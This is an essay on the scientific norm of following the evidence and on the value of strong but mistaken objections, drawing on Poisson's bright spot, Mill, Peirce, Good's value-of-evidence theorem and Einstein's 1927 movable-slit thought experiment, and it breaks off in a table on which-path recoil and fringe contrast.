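# Following the Evidence in Science, and What Strong but Mistaken Arguments Contribute

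## The norm, the rival habit and what counts as progress

An epistemic norm is a rule about how people ought to form, keep or change their beliefs, or conduct an inquiry. One that has a special standing in science is to look for evidence and arguments on a question, including unwelcome ones, and change your view as far as they warrant. Many scientists and philosophers think that science advances because scientists follow this norm, while people in other walks of life tend to avoid views that contradict their own. Many also think that a well-made objection can help a theory even when the objection fails. Physicists usually illustrate this with Albert Einstein, whose unsuccessful objections to quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, revealed some of its strangest consequences.

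### Poisson's bright spot

An older and simpler case than Einstein's comes from optics. In 1818 the French Academy of Sciences was running a prize competition on diffraction, the spreading of light at the edges of objects, which produces bright and dark bands called fringes. Most members of the Academy followed Isaac Newton in believing that light was a stream of particles, a view known as the emission theory. In July, Augustin Fresnel, a young civil engineer, submitted an entry that treated light as a wave. One of the five judges, the mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson, rejected the wave theory.

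Fresnel treated every uncovered point of a wave passing an obstacle as a source of new, small waves. To find the brightness at a point behind the obstacle, he added up the small waves that arrive there. Waves that travel equal distances reinforce one another, and waves whose paths differ by half a wavelength cancel. Poisson worked out the sum for a round opaque disc with the light source on its axis. Every point on the rim is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so the waves from around the rim arrive there in step. He found that the centre should be as bright as it would be without the disc.

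In the usual story, which Kosmann-Schwarzbach (2022) tells in *Seven Concepts Attributed to Siméon-Denis Poisson*, Poisson thought this consequence absurd and suggested the experiment to disprove the theory. François Arago, another of the judges, carried it out. According to Crease (2014), in *The spot in the shadow*, he used a flame, filters and a 2 mm metal disc stuck to a glass plate with wax. He saw the bright spot, and Fresnel won the prize.

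Arago's official report, read to the Academy on 15 March 1819 and reprinted in the *Oeuvres d'Augustin Fresnel*, is more restrained. In its two sentences on Poisson's deduction, Arago called the result "singulier" (odd, or remarkable) and added that a direct experiment had confirmed the calculation perfectly. He did not mention absurdity. He gave far more space to ordinary fringes. Fresnel had measured 125 of them, with the light source between ten centimetres and six metres from the obstacle, and Arago singled out only ten in which the gap between measurement and theory was larger than in the rest.

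The philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that the spot mattered less to the judges than legend has it. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, summarises Worrall's finding that they paid much more attention to Fresnel's account of the fringes at a straight edge, which physicists had long known and the emission theory had struggled to explain. Most of the natural scientists in Schindler's own survey, by contrast, said they generally preferred successful predictions of the unknown. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, note that Ronald Giere had read the episode differently from Worrall. They add that a striking prediction and a good account of old data often arrive together, which makes it hard to tell which persuaded anyone. Arago's report gives more space to the fringes than to the spot, which favours Worrall. But the fringe measurements tested only where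 the bands fall, and Arago took the spot as a sign that Fresnel's formulas would also give their brightness correctly.

The spot did not end the dispute either. According to the Académie des sciences' *350 Years of Science*, which follows the historian Dominique Pestre, Poisson admired the mathematics of Fresnel's theory without really accepting that Newton's optics had to be abandoned. Supporters of the emission theory stayed active for years. The Victorian historian William Whewell records in *Reception of the Undulatory Theory* that the Imperial Academy at St Petersburg was still offering a prize in December 1826 for freeing the wave theory from objections. He blamed the delay on the slow publication of Fresnel's papers.

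### Following the evidence, and failing to

Following the evidence has two parts, seeking and revising, and the people in this story did them to different degrees. Poisson was very good at seeking. He worked through the mathematics of a theory he disbelieved far enough to find a consequence that its author had missed. Fresnel is the better example of revising. He had earlier explained the fringes outside a shadow as the result of direct light meeting light reflected from the edge of the obstacle. He then found that some fringes were away from their calculated positions by six or seven times the uncertainty of his observations. The back and the cutting edge of a razor also gave identical fringes, which reflection at the edge could not explain. So Fresnel dropped the hypothesis, and wrote of "the error into which I had first fallen".

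It is harder to judge whether Poisson revised his view enough. Fresnel conceded in his prize memoir that the wave theory had not yet explained polarisation, the property that makes some light behave differently depending on the orientation of a crystal it passes through. A physicist who kept to the emission theory in 1819 was therefore not clearly defying the evidence. Much of the norm depends on the phrase "as far as they warrant", and two people can both accept the norm and disagree about what it requires.

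People avoid contrary views when they don't look for evidence and arguments against what they believe, don't answer them, or suppress them. Poisson would have been guilty of this if he had kept his deduction to himself, and the judges if they had dismissed the experiment as not worth doing. Someone who examines the case against a view and still holds it is not avoiding contrary views. Observers easily confuse the two because both look like stubbornness. Some philosophers, including Thomas Kuhn, have argued that some stubbornness is good for science.

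Later writers reconstruct Poisson's objection as follows. If Fresnel's formulas are right, the centre of a disc's shadow is bright. The centre of a disc's shadow is not bright. Therefore Fresnel's formulas are wrong. The reasoning is valid and the first premise is true, but the second is false. It was reasonable at the time, because shadows in ordinary life have no bright centres. Even an eclipse shows none, because, as the physicist Hal Metcalf explained to Crease, the Moon is not nearly round enough and the Sun is too broad a source. Crease also mentions that two scientists had noticed the spot a century earlier and had not known what to make of it. Poisson's premise was still reasonable, because the sensible standard is what a competent person in the field could have been expected to know, not every observation that anyone had ever made.

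A strong mistaken argument has explicit steps and premises that were reasonable when its author put it forward, but its conclusion or one of its premises turned out to be false. By contrast, a second entry in the same competition contained careless errors. Arago found that its author had not known the English physicist Thomas Young's work on the interference of light, or the paper that Fresnel had published in 1816. The part on how rays affect one another contained several plain mistakes. Correcting them could not teach anyone anything new about light, because the corrections were already in print.

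Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to reject a premise, and in Poisson's argument the doubtful premise made clear which experiment would settle the matter. After the prize, Poisson pointed out to Fresnel that the same formula is easy to solve for the centre of a circular opening. Fresnel calculated that at certain distances the centre of the light coming through should be almost black. When he looked through his magnifier at those distances, he saw what Arago described as an ink stain in the middle. Other strong but mistaken arguments are harder to test because the false assumption is a hidden premise, which the argument needs but does not state and which perhaps nobody has noticed.

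### Three senses of commitment to truth

People who praise science for following the evidence often call this a commitment to truth, and the phrase can mean at least three things: wanting one's beliefs to be true, responding to evidence, or asserting only what one believes. A person can easily do one of these without the others.

Someone can sincerely want the truth and still read only what agrees with them, because they are sure they already have it. A researcher who cares mainly about a prize, by contrast, may track the evidence very closely, knowing that rivals will be glad to expose a mistake. Stegenga (2023), in *Justifying Scientific Progress*, cites an argument by Haixin Dang and Liam Kofi Bright that scientists need not believe the claims they put forward as scientifically justified, particularly in large collaborations. Someone who thinks a hypothesis has a thirty per cent chance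 of being true may help the field by making the best case for it, so long as she gives it up when the evidence turns against it.

The norm of following the evidence requires scientists to adjust their views in response to evidence and to go looking for it. Proof that they love truth or argue like advocates would therefore not show whether they follow the norm.

### Four accounts of scientific progress

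Whether a failed objection can be part of scientific progress depends on what progress is, and philosophers have four main answers. Philosophers, notably Alexander Bird, also distinguish what constitutes progress from what merely contributes to it. A large research grant, for example, may contribute to progress, but receiving it is not itself an advance in science.

For Karl Popper, science progresses when its theories get closer to the truth. He defined one theory as closer to the truth than another if it keeps all the other's true consequences and adds no false ones, while gaining at least one truth or shedding at least one falsehood. Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed in 1974 that this definition fails because under it no false theory is ever closer to the truth than another false theory. Ilkka Niiniluoto kept the idea but replaced the definition with measures of how far a theory lies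 from the true answer to a question. He also distinguishes a theory's actual closeness to the truth from our estimate of it, which is the average of the theory's closeness to each possible answer, weighted by how probable the evidence makes that answer. A failed objection doesn't change how close the theory is to the truth, but it may improve our estimate. On this account, the objection is therefore only a means to progress, although an experiment it provokes may lead to new truths.

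Bird holds that science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires both truth and justification. Nobody can know the conclusion of a failed objection, because it is false, but the derivation inside the objection may be sound. Once Poisson had done his calculation, physicists could know that Fresnel's formulas imply a bright spot, and they would still have known this if Arago had seen only shadow. It seems odd to deny that knowledge of what a theory implies is scientific knowledge. If it is, then the derivation in a failed objection can constitute progress on Bird's account, though the false conclusion cannot.

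Kuhn and Larry Laudan measured progress by problems solved, and let each discipline or tradition judge what counts as a solution. Laudan also counted a theory's unsolved difficulties against it, so a new objection makes things worse at first, and the person who raised it gets credit, if at all, only through whoever answers it. Yafeng Shan revised the account in 2019 so that articulating a problem is as much an advance as proposing a solution. A failed objection that reveals a real problem would then itself be progress. Stegenga rejects this, and compares merely stating a problem to asking a rhetorical question that nobody answers.

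Finn Dellsén argues that science progresses when understanding increases, and by understanding he means the ability to explain and predict things correctly. Here too the derivation inside a failed objection may count directly, because physicists understand more when they can use a theory to predict a new phenomenon than when they have not worked out its consequences. An objection that doesn't help anyone explain or predict anything more is at best a means to progress. Dellsén does not require justification. His example is Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid, which relied on a theory of heat that was still speculative. Stegenga replies that the explanation's success itself gave that theory some justification, so the example does not show understanding increasing without justification.

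Stegenga's own proposal leaves the most room for failed objections to count as progress. He argues that science progresses when justification changes, whether up or down, and that truth is not required. His example of a downward change is ego depletion, the idea that self-control is a limited resource that gets used up. A 1998 experiment supported the idea, larger experiments later failed to replicate the result, and Stegenga counts that failure as progress.

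One way to make this exact is to take the probability of a hypothesis given the new evidence and subtract its probability beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge in 1819 gave Fresnel's theory one chance in five, and thought the spot 90 per cent likely if the theory was right and 1 per cent likely if it was wrong. Seeing the spot should then have raised the theory's probability from 0.20 to about 0.96. Had the judge thought the spot an even bet in any case, the same sight would have raised it only to about 0.31. The belief that made the spot look like a refutation is the same belief that made it such good evidence once it appeared. (Worrall's judges need not have been unreasonable in dwelling on the fringes, since 125 close agreements would be very unlikely too if the theory were badly wrong.)

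This generosity has a drawback. If falls in justification count as progress, then a misleading objection that lowers confidence in a true theory also counts, at least until someone answers it. Anyone who ties progress to truth will think this is backwards. Dellsén and Darrell Rowbottom both hold that justification is only instrumental to progress. In support of his view, Stegenga cites a study in which Moti Mizrahi and Wesley Buckwalter found that justification matters to people's intuitive judgements about progress. The dispute remains open, but it matters less for failed objections than it might seem, because on all these accounts a failed objection can at least contribute to progress.

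This lets us state the two claims without choosing an account. The first is that following the evidence drives scientific progress. Research communities whose members seek out contrary evidence and revise their views accordingly make more progress than others, and they do so for that reason. Cases in which avoidance or stubbornness helped progress would count against this claim, as would signs that scientists advance while hardly following the norm at all. The second is that strong mistaken arguments contribute to progress by leaving the theories they challenge better tested, better understood or more precise than they would otherwise have been by that date. Objections that merely held back a sound theory would count against this claim. A few famous successes cannot establish it, since people have much less reason to remember the failed objections that led nowhere.

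## Philosophical arguments for and against hearing the other side

Philosophers argued for hearing the other side long before anyone measured its effects. Whether research communities that do so make more progress is a question for history and experiment, but the philosophical arguments suggest why listening might help and when a person may reasonably refuse.

### Mill on silenced opinions

The best-known defence of hearing the other side is *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill was attacking censorship, whether by governments or by public hostility, and he argued that people who silence an opinion lose something whether it is true, partly true or false. He also thought that people are entitled to trust their own judgement only if they look for objections to it.

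An opinion we reject may be true, and anyone who refuses to hear it because they are sure it is false is treating their own certainty as infallible. Mill considered the objection that governments already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgement, so they may suppress harmful falsehoods on the same basis. He replied that we are justified in acting on an opinion because it has survived every attempt to refute it, and that forbidding those attempts destroys the justification. Even Newton's physics, he wrote, would deserve less confidence if nobody were free to question it. Less than sixty years later Einstein had replaced it with a more accurate theory, which strengthens Mill's point. Mill also thought that suppression could defeat the truth. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down each time. The advantage of truth, in his view, is that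 people tend to rediscover a true opinion, perhaps centuries later.

Mill thought the most common case was that each side has part of the truth. His example was Jean-Jacques Rousseau's attack on civilisation in the eighteenth century, when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill judged that the prevailing opinion was closer to the truth than Rousseau's and contained much less error. But he thought Rousseau had noticed what it left out, such as the worth of a simple life and the demoralising effect of artificial society.

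Mill's argument for hearing opinions that are simply false comes close to the claim that strong mistaken arguments contribute to progress. He argued that people who never have to answer objections forget the grounds of their beliefs, and eventually even what the beliefs mean. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." People must hear the objections from those who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers. Where there are no such opponents, people should invent the best case opponents could have made. Mill exempted mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to say on the wrong side, but not physical science. He thought nobody understands the reasons for placing the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits without knowing why an Earth-centred system fails.

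The benefit Mill describes is mostly that believers grasp again what an earlier generation had worked out. Poisson's objection to Fresnel did more, because not even Fresnel had known that his formulas implied a bright spot. So Mill probably understated what a false objection can do in science. But his evidence is a few examples, mostly from religion and politics. He also admitted that free discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, and that calmer bystanders gain most from it. Psychologists have since tested how partisans read contrary evidence.

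Letting people object is also different from listening to all of them. Mill imagined an opponent who says that ordinary people can leave objections to specialists. He answered that the specialists would still need to know the objections in their most puzzling form. That is a weaker conclusion than he wanted for society at large, but the norm of following the evidence requires only this of scientists, who are the specialists.

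### Peirce on settling belief

Mill assumed that people want the truth. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce tried to do without this assumption in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877). He described doubt as an irritation, belief as a calm state, and inquiry as the struggle to get from doubt to belief. On this view, the only aim of inquiry is to settle opinion, so any method that did so would be good enough. Peirce compared four methods.

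The method of tenacity, as Peirce described it, is to repeat one's belief to oneself and turn away from anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper, in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thought it would be impertinent to call someone who follows the method consistently irrational, because such a person does not set out to be rational. He thought the method fails because people meet others who disagree, and it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

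The method of authority applies tenacity to a whole society, with an institution teaching the approved doctrine and silencing its critics. Peirce rated it far above individual tenacity and credited it with some of the most majestic buildings on Earth. But no institution can regulate every opinion. Some people will also notice that people in other countries and centuries have believed otherwise, and that they hold their own beliefs only by accident of birth.

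The method Peirce called a priori lets people talk freely and adopt whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should be proportional to the lengths of strings that sound in harmony, while Kepler preferred a scheme of nested geometrical solids. Peirce complained that this makes inquiry a matter of taste, which follows fashion, and that metaphysicians have therefore never reached any fixed agreement.

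The last method, science, lets something that our thinking does not affect determine our beliefs, so anyone who investigates far enough will reach the same conclusion. It is also the only one of the four methods that a person can apply wrongly. Scientists can discover by further investigation that their procedures were bad, whereas someone using the method of tenacity is applying it correctly no matter what he shuts out.

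One difficulty is that Peirce rejected tenacity and authority because they do not settle opinion permanently, yet he admitted that authority can keep belief steady for longer than a lifetime. If settling opinion is the only aim, that should be good enough for most people. At the end of the essay he appealed instead to our wish for our opinions to agree with the facts, although he had earlier dismissed as a fancy the idea that we seek true opinions. The best reply on his behalf is that the two aims coincide for anyone who reflects, because once you see that something unconnected with the facts produced your belief, you begin to doubt it and it is no longer settled. Peirce claimed this only of "some people".

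Peirce disagreed with Mill about the value of inventing opponents. He thought discussion was idle without real doubt, and saw no point in arguing about something everyone already believed. Poisson did doubt the wave theory, but Fresnel's formulas would have implied the bright spot even if Poisson had believed the theory and looked for problems only as an exercise. Real doubt probably matters more for motivating people to look for objections than for making the objections useful.

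### What free evidence is worth

In a three-page note of 1967, the British mathematician I. J. Good calculated the value of looking at more evidence, something neither Mill nor Peirce had tried to do. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out Good's proof and traces its forerunners. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

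Good considered someone who must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write P(Hᵢ) for the probability she gives hypothesis i, and uᵢⱼ for how good it would be to choose act j if that hypothesis is true. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is

max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

Suppose that she can first make a free observation with possible results Eₖ, update her probabilities, and then choose. What she can expect is now

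Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [max over j of Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) uᵢⱼ]

Good proved that someone who looks at free evidence before choosing an act can expect to do at least as well as if she chose now. The act that looks best now will still be available after every result, so she can keep it or switch to one that looks better in light of the result. On average she does strictly better, unless a single act would be a best choice whatever the result. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare her to a government that wants to raise total income. If it can set the best tax scheme for each state separately, it will do at least as well as with one scheme for the whole country.

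Suppose theory A has probability 0.6 and theory B has probability 0.4, and the only aim is to choose the true one. A test favours one theory or the other, and is equally likely to be right whichever is true.

| | No test | Test right 80% of the time | Test right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the test favours A | – | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Probability of A if the test favours A | – | 0.86 | 0.65 |
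| Probability of A if the test favours B | – | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Chance of backing the true theory | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With the better test, the best choice is whichever theory the result favours, and the chance of success rises to 0.8. With the weaker test, A remains the better choice even when the result favours B, so the result cannot change the choice and the chance of success stays at 0.6. A test of this kind helps only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

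Weak evidence can be worth having if more of it is on the way. If theory A starts with a 0.6 chance of being true and its rival B with 0.4, and three independent tests, each right 55 per cent of the time, all favour B, then B becomes slightly more probable than A. Someone who plans to switch from A to B only in that event has about a 0.612 chance of backing the true theory, compared with 0.6 for someone who never switches. The gain is small, but any one of the tests alone would give no gain at all. Much contrary evidence in science is similarly weak.

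The theorem is about expectations, judged by one's own probabilities before seeing the evidence. Even the 80 per cent test has a 0.12 chance of leading someone from the true theory to the false one, but it is worth consulting because it has a 0.32 chance of leading them from the false theory to the true one.

### Where the theorem stops

Good assumed that gathering evidence takes no money or time and doesn't keep you from doing something else, and Ahmed and Salow stress how many cases this excludes. The theorem therefore gives nobody a reason to read everything on a subject before writing a paper about it. In the example, the better test is worth buying only if it costs less than a fifth of what backing the true theory is worth, and the weaker test is worth nothing. A scientist who ignores a poor objection because answering it would take a month is therefore not violating Good's theorem.

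The observation must also not change the value of the acts. Schwarz points out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that learning who the villain is spoils a crime novel. Someone deciding whether to read the novel or a biography may sensibly refuse to see a plot summary first.

A more important assumption for science is that people will update correctly. For Good, this means updating by conditionalisation, so that on learning E they give each hypothesis the probability they previously gave it on the supposition that E is true. Suppose someone believes that the 55 per cent test is right 80 per cent of the time. She will switch to B whenever the result favours B, so consulting the test lowers her chance of backing the true theory from 0.6 to 0.55. Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who traced failures of the theorem to faults such as taking signals at face value, wishful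 thinking and obstinacy. If people read evidence as badly as some experiments suggest, they may sometimes have reason to avoid it, though it would usually be better to find out how reliable the test is.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a stranger case, in which you reason correctly and are still misled. A clock has one hand, which can point to any of sixty unmarked positions, and you can tell where it points only to within one position. If it is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so you will think the hand is probably at an even position, and you will be wrong. The same thing happens wherever the hand is. If someone sells bets on odd and even that cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, a glance will always lead you to buy the losing bet. The case depends on the contested idea that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If you knew that your evidence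 was "52, 53 or 54", you could work out that the hand was at 53. A scientist who has an exact record of what an instrument showed, and knows how it works, is much less likely to be misled in this way.

Finally, Good assumed that rational people maximise expected value. On the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, they may also give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. The theory values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by some function of the probability p of doing at least that well, such as p², instead of by p itself.

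*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a lottery of a hundred tickets to show how weighting by p² can lead you to refuse free information. The safe option pays $1,000 whatever your ticket. The risky option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If you weight by p² and care about money dollar for dollar, the risky option is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000, or about $990, so you prefer the safe one. Now someone offers to tell you, for free, whether your ticket is among the first eleven. If it is, the risky option will be worth about $1,653 to you and you will switch to it. If it is not, both options pay the same. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the risky option, which you now think worse, so you decline the offer.

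Buchak suggested that declining evidence may be sensible in practice but still a fault in an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that her theory does not support this distinction, because someone who pursues accurate beliefs with the same caution will sometimes do better, by that standard, to avoid evidence. They leave open whether this justifies avoiding evidence or counts against the caution. The exception doesn't affect the example of the two theories. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the cautious person values a plan at the square of its chance of success. That is 0.36 without the better test and 0.64 with it, so she will want the test. She would prefer to go without it only if she cared about more than picking the right theory, such as how accurate her degree of confidence is.

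### The dogmatism paradox

A different argument against listening, devised by Saul Kripke and published by Gilbert Harman in 1973, starts from what a person already knows. Suppose I know that p is true. Then any evidence against p is evidence for something false, so it is misleading. I know this too, because it follows from what I know. I ought to disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I may ignore any future evidence against it.

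Peirce's friend had reasoned in much the same way. The friend argued that Peirce should not read a newspaper that might turn him against free trade, since Peirce admitted that free trade was the true doctrine and did not want to believe anything untrue.

Harman's reply, now the standard one, is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. I may know p today and be entitled to conclude that any evidence against it is misleading. If I then come across strong evidence against p, I may no longer know p, and I lose my reason for thinking that the evidence is misleading. Suppose, for simplicity, that knowing something requires a probability of at least 0.95, and that I give p a probability of 0.99. If a test that is right 95 per cent of the time then comes out against p, the probability falls to about 0.84. I no longer know p, even if it is true, so I can't dismiss the test on the ground that I know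 p.

This deals with evidence that has already arrived, but Peirce's friend was recommending that one avoid the evidence while one still has the knowledge. Someone who gives p a probability of 0.99 is not certain of it, and Good's theorem shows that, by their own lights, free evidence cannot lower the expected value of what they go on to do, though it may be worth very little. One such test could not change which side I would back, but two independent tests could, and would raise my chance of backing the truth from 0.990 to about 0.997. A gain that small is a good reason not to put much effort into the tests, but not a reason to avoid their results. The dogmatist can resist this argument only by insisting that whoever knows p may treat it as certain when deciding whether to look.

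### Arguments one cannot fault

Plato's Socrates tells his companions that they must go wherever the argument takes them. Taken literally, this is bad advice, because some arguments that nothing moves have no obvious flaw, so it isn't obvious what the ideal requires. Bertrand Russell refused to rank Thomas Aquinas with the best philosophers because he thought Aquinas already had his conclusions and was looking for arguments to support them. *What the Problem with Russell Isn't* (2009) discusses a critic, Nelson, who took Russell to mean that a belief is permissible only if it has the greatest "argument value" of the beliefs available.

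The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a different account in *Following the Argument Where It Leads* (2011). According to the summary in Kelly's *Online Papers*, the ideal involves "a kind of modalized reasonableness". On the natural reading, this means that your beliefs are reasonable given the evidence you have, and that you would have believed something else if the evidence had pointed elsewhere. This makes sense of Russell's complaint, whether or not it was fair to Aquinas, because someone whose conclusions are fixed in advance may have excellent arguments for them but would have held them without the arguments.

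Kelly also discusses the use of common sense, in the manner of G. E. Moore, to reject surprising philosophical theories. Moore thought he was more certain that he had hands than that the premises of any sceptical argument were true, so he rejected a premise even when he could not say what was wrong with it. This is compatible with following the argument, so long as the rejected premise has less support than the common-sense belief it threatens. But common sense can be wrong, as it was in Poisson's case. On Kelly's account, the test is whether Poisson would give up that belief after Arago's experiment.

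One worry about this account is that a person could respond perfectly to any evidence they encountered while deliberately avoiding evidence. The best reply is that people who do this usually fail the same test, because their beliefs would stay the same whatever the evidence was. Peirce's friend would have gone on believing in free trade even if the newspaper had contained a decisive case against it. A harder problem is that we can rarely observe what someone would have believed if the evidence had been different, so it is difficult to tell who meets the ideal.

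Jeremy Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that one may sometimes refuse to follow an argument. On his account, you are open-minded towards a counterargument only if you are willing to become less confident if you spend significant time on it, find each step compelling and can't find a flaw. But you can know that a conclusion is false without finding the flaw in the argument for it, as with trick proofs that 1 equals 0. Fantl thinks this is also true of many controversial matters in ethics, politics, religion and science. He adds that you should act on what you know. If you know that an argument is misleading, then in standard situations you should not be willing to let it lower your confidence, which means you should not engage with it open-mindedly.

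His most interesting point is that inexperience can protect knowledge. Suppose, with invented figures, that you are 90 per cent sure of a view, and that if the view is true, a certain argument against it contains a mistake. An amateur would miss the mistake nine times out of ten and an expert one time in ten. If the view is false, there is no mistake to find. After finding no mistake, an amateur should still be about 89 per cent sure of the view, but an expert should be only about 47 per cent sure. An amateur whose confidence drops as far as the expert's makes the same error as the person who took a 55 per cent test for an 80 per cent one.

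Fantl's permission is therefore weakest where the norm of hearing the other side matters most to science, among specialists judging arguments in their own field. Like Harman, he accepts that apparently flawless arguments sometimes destroy knowledge. He also quotes Russell's opinion that open-mindedness has limits in theory but is almost always wise to advocate in practice. Mill's reason is that people who are wrongly sure feel just as certain as people who know, and will think the permission is meant for them.

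Even when you know an argument is wrong, you may gain something from finding the mistake. A mathematician who is certain that 1 does not equal 0 can still learn from a trick proof which step is illegitimate. Fantl also objects to engaging closed-mindedly, which he thinks is in many situations insincere, disrespectful or ineffective, though he allows exceptions, such as correcting errors that are easy to correct. But a scientist who says openly, "I think you are wrong and I want to find out where", is not being insincere, and most colleagues would take it as a compliment. Fantl's case is much better as an account of how a lay person may treat a clever argument than of how scientists should treat one another.

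### Whether belief has a norm of truth

All these disputes assume that there is something wrong with believing falsely or against the evidence. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, denies that this is always so. True beliefs are often valuable, he argues, but only for moral, personal or aesthetic reasons. Doctors have a moral duty to find out what cures diseases, just as drivers have a moral duty to drive carefully, and the doctors' duty no more requires a special norm of belief than the drivers' duty requires a special norm of driving. You do nothing wrong by being mistaken about how many blades of grass there are on his lawn, if nothing depends on the number and you keep your opinion to yourself. His harder example is John, who has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family, feels well, and does not take the simple test that would reveal it. Papineau supposes that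 the truth would make no practical difference to anybody, and concludes that John has done nothing wrong.

Kelly had objected to such views, arguing that something has gone wrong whenever a person believes a falsehood, even if nobody is worse off. Papineau compares this with chess. When we call a move the best on the board, we assume that the player wants to win. If winning has no value on this occasion, it does not follow that she ought to make the move. Likewise, when we call a belief unjustified, we assume that truth matters, and usually it does.

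Others, including Ralph Wedgwood, reply that a norm of truth is part of what makes a state a belief instead of a hope or a wish, so nobody could have beliefs without being subject to it. Papineau answers by imagining "schmelievers", whose states of mind arise from perception and guide action just as ours do, but who have no general rule that such states should be true. He thinks they would be doing nothing wrong in cases where nothing of value depends on the truth. Even if people can't help matching their beliefs to their evidence, that doesn't show that they always ought to, just as the fact that we can't help blinking doesn't show that we always ought to blink.

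Papineau notes that in all his examples people control which evidence reaches them but do not ignore evidence they already have. On his account, then, people have a real choice about seeking evidence but little about revising their beliefs in response to it. His examples differ most from science when it comes to seeking evidence. He has to stipulate that John's diagnosis will make no difference to anybody, and an inquirer can seldom know this before looking. He also considers the argument that people should avoid error because others may rely on what they say, but answers that it fails for beliefs nobody will ever pass on. Scientists publish their beliefs, so they have ordinary moral reasons to seek out contrary evidence, and many also have personal reasons because they care about the answer for its own sake.

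The norm can therefore survive in science without any special norm of belief behind it. But if Papineau is right, it binds scientists only to the extent that following it does good, and a scientist whose stubbornness helped colleagues find the truth would not have broken any other rule.

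## Einstein's 1927 and 1930 thought experiments against quantum mechanics

Einstein's debate with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr over quantum mechanics began at the fifth Solvay conference in Brussels in October 1927. Much of the familiar story comes from Bohr's *Discussions with Einstein on Epistemological Problems in Atomic Physics* (1949). He wrote it some twenty years later and still thought he had been right, so letters and papers from the time are a useful check.

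### The uncertainty principle

Light and matter both behave in some ways like waves and in others like particles. Light comes in packets called photons, an idea Einstein proposed. A photon of frequency f and wavelength λ has energy hf and momentum h/λ, where h is Planck's constant, a very small number that sets the scale of quantum effects. The momentum rule also holds for electrons. Physicists can calculate from the wave how likely a particle is to turn up in each place, but usually not where it will turn up.

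In 1927 Werner Heisenberg pointed out a consequence now called the uncertainty principle: the more definite a particle's position, the less definite its momentum. In its modern form,

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

The reduced Planck constant, ħ, is h divided by 2π. Δx is the spread in the results physicists would get if they measured the position of many particles prepared in the same way, and Δp is the corresponding spread for momentum.

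The behavior of waves makes this plausible. A wave spreads out after passing through a hole, and it spreads more when the hole is narrower. The sideways momentum of a particle that has passed through a hole of width Δx is therefore uncertain by roughly h/Δx. Similarly, a shutter that opens for a time Δt lets through a short burst of waves with frequencies spread over a range of about 1/Δt. Since energy is h times frequency, the energy is uncertain by roughly h/Δt. The exact relation is ΔE × Δt ≥ ħ/2.

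Bohr thought nobody would ever get past these limits, but Einstein thought a fuller description of individual particles was possible. According to Bohr, Einstein hoped to reach it by tracking the momentum and energy that each particle exchanges with the apparatus.

### The movable slit

In the 1927 experiment, as Bohr described it, a particle passes through a single slit in one screen, then through a second screen with two slits, and leaves a spot on a photographic plate. The spots from many particles build up into bright and dark fringes, even if the particles arrive one at a time. If someone covers either of the two slits, the fringes disappear.

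Einstein suggested a way to find out which of the two slits each particle went through while leaving both open. A particle heading for the upper slit must turn upwards at the first screen, so it pushes that screen down, while a particle heading for the lower slit pushes it up. An experimenter who lets the first screen move freely and measures its recoil will know the path. She can make this measurement after the particle has hit the plate, so it seems the fringes should survive.

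Bohr had an answer by the next day, according to Starke, Maziero and colleagues (2026), in *Bohr's complementarity*. Suppose that the two slits are a distance d apart and a distance L beyond the first screen. The directions to them differ by an angle of about d/L, so the two possible recoils differ by (h/λ) × (d/L). To tell them apart, the experimenter must know the momentum of the first screen at least that well. But if the screen also obeys the uncertainty principle, its position is then uncertain by about h divided by this difference:

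Δx ≈ λL/d

This is exactly the distance between neighbouring fringes if the plate is as far beyond the two slits as the first screen is in front of them. In that arrangement, shifting the first slit sideways shifts the whole pattern by the same amount. Each particle therefore adds its spot to a pattern displaced by an unknown distance, and the spots blur into an even grey. With green light, slits a tenth of a millimetre apart and one metre from the slits to the plate, the fringes are 5 mm apart, so the experimenter could learn the path only by leaving the position of the first slit uncertain by about that much.

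The estimate is rough. Starke and colleagues use ħ/2 instead of h, which makes the smallest possible position uncertainty only about a thirteenth of the fringe spacing, too small to blur the pattern much. But with so small an uncertainty in position, the recoil doesn't reliably show which path was taken. The table assumes a screen with the smallest uncertainties that quantum mechanics allows and a bell-shaped spread of momentum.

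| Uncertainty in the screen's momentum, as a share of the difference between the recoils | Paths guessed correctly from the recoil | Uncertainty in the screen's position, as a share of the fringe spacing | Fringe contrast that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.08 | 88% |
| 1/2 | 84% | 0.16 | 61% |
| 1/4 | 98% | 0.32 | 14% |

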